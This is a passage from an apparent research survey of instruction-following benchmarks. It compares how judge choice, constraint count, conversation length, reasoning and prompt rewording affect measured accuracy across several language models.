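Claude Opus 4.6 may have an advantage on the rubric split because it wrote the tasks, had to solve each one during construction, and was one of the three judges. It passed 82.0% of its own answers, while the other two judges, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, passed 73.3% and 74.2% of them. This isn't clear evidence of favouritism, because Claude was also the most lenient judge for most other models. It still ranked first under both of the other judges, but changing the judge doesn't remove any advantage it gained from writing and solving the tasks.

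A model's whole-request score differed by 7.1 points on average between the strictest judge and the most lenient, but the models' rankings hardly changed (all correlations between rankings were at least 0.97). Judges agreed less well about individual criteria. They gave the same verdict on about 93% to 95% of them, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53 to 0.64.

The results show that these models often miss strict format requirements but meet most ordinary requests about tone and content. To compare format and meaning properly, a benchmark would need to include both kinds of constraint in the same tasks and match their base rates.

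### More constraints, longer conversations and more reasoning

In ComplexIF's program-checked split, average whole-request accuracy was 33.4% for tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. In the rubric split, it fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20, although only 24 tasks had that many.

Failures tended to cluster in the same tasks. In program-checked tasks with three constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 60.5% of the individual constraints. If failures were independent, it would have met all three constraints in about 22% of tasks (0.605³), but it did so in 31.6%. Xu, Chen and colleagues suggest that some tasks make every constraint in them harder to meet.

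Per-constraint accuracy in that split did not fall as constraints were added, and they conclude that extra constraints don't make each one harder to meet. However, their filter may hide this effect. A difficult constraint is more likely to pass the filter alone than with two others, because the assistant has to meet all three in a single answer. The tasks with several constraints may therefore contain easier constraints. Vasileva kept average difficulty similar and found that each extra constraint multiplied per-constraint accuracy by about 0.92.

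Conversation length had no detectable effect between 4 and 10 user turns, and models followed early constraints as reliably as recent ones. Much longer conversations do seem to cause problems. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations, using constraints from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky". From the first turn to the last, average accuracy fell by 26% with a single constraint and by 63% when the user gradually added constraints, up to three. Replacing an old constraint with a new one restored accuracy to about its initial level, so conversation length was not the only problem.

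The difference may be partly due to who wrote the earlier replies, not just to length. In SEQUOR, the tested model writes every reply, so an early lapse stays in the conversation and may encourage more. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier replies, some of which show how to follow the constraints correctly.

Reasoning before answering raised whole-request accuracy on the program-checked split from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. The average response grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. Reasoning also affects the main comparison, because the proprietary models used it and most of the open ones did not. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 27B would have scored above Claude Opus 4.6.

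Simply telling a model to plan first may not have the same effect. When Vasileva tried this with Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, results did not consistently improve, perhaps because these models already reason before they answer. Allowing longer outputs helped some models more. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved Claude 4.7 Opus from tenth place to second. In a separate test of three other models, taking the best of five attempts helped only about two fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because models tended to repeat their mistakes.

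### Does a reworded request give the same result?

Often it does not, even when the meaning and the check stay the same. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and varied only the wording of that constraint. Averages for nine models were:

| Wording | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
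| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

The third wording is natural, yet it lowered accuracy by 18 points. In a related test of 11 models, "Use no word count except N" caused the largest drop in accuracy, from 49.2% to 18.7%. That wording also reversed the order of 24.1% of the pairs of models that could be compared, and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth.

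Ambiguity to human readers doesn't explain these differences. All five annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, but models followed it 12.2 percentage points less often than they followed the simplest wording.

A similar test required a keyword to appear exactly once, which is close to an L3 request for "hooray". Average success across six models fell from 77.4% with a positive wording to 44.3% with an "avoid" wording, mostly because models left the keyword out. But for JSON, the "avoid" wording did better, with 20.6% success against 13.1%, so no single style of request is best for every constraint. GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning turned off, so the effects may be smaller for models that reason before answering.

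*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* tests consistency across ten versions of each IFEval prompt. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but passed all ten versions only 78.4% of the time. Wording doesn't explain the whole drop, because some versions change a number or add another request. When the test included only the original and three rephrased versions, GPT-5 passed all four 90.4% of the time. Part of the drop also occurs because passing several versions is harder than passing one. Ten independent attempts with a 95.9% success rate would all succeed only 66% of the time. GPT-5's 78.4% is higher than that, so its failures were concentrated in particular prompts.

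These effects are large enough to matter when comparing specification levels. In SteerEval, zero-shot prompting on Gemma scored only 6% of the scale lower at L3 than at L2. If rewording can change success by 18 percentage points, rephrasing the L3 requests might close or widen that gap. Testing several wordings of every concept at all three levels would show how much of the difference comes from the level itself.
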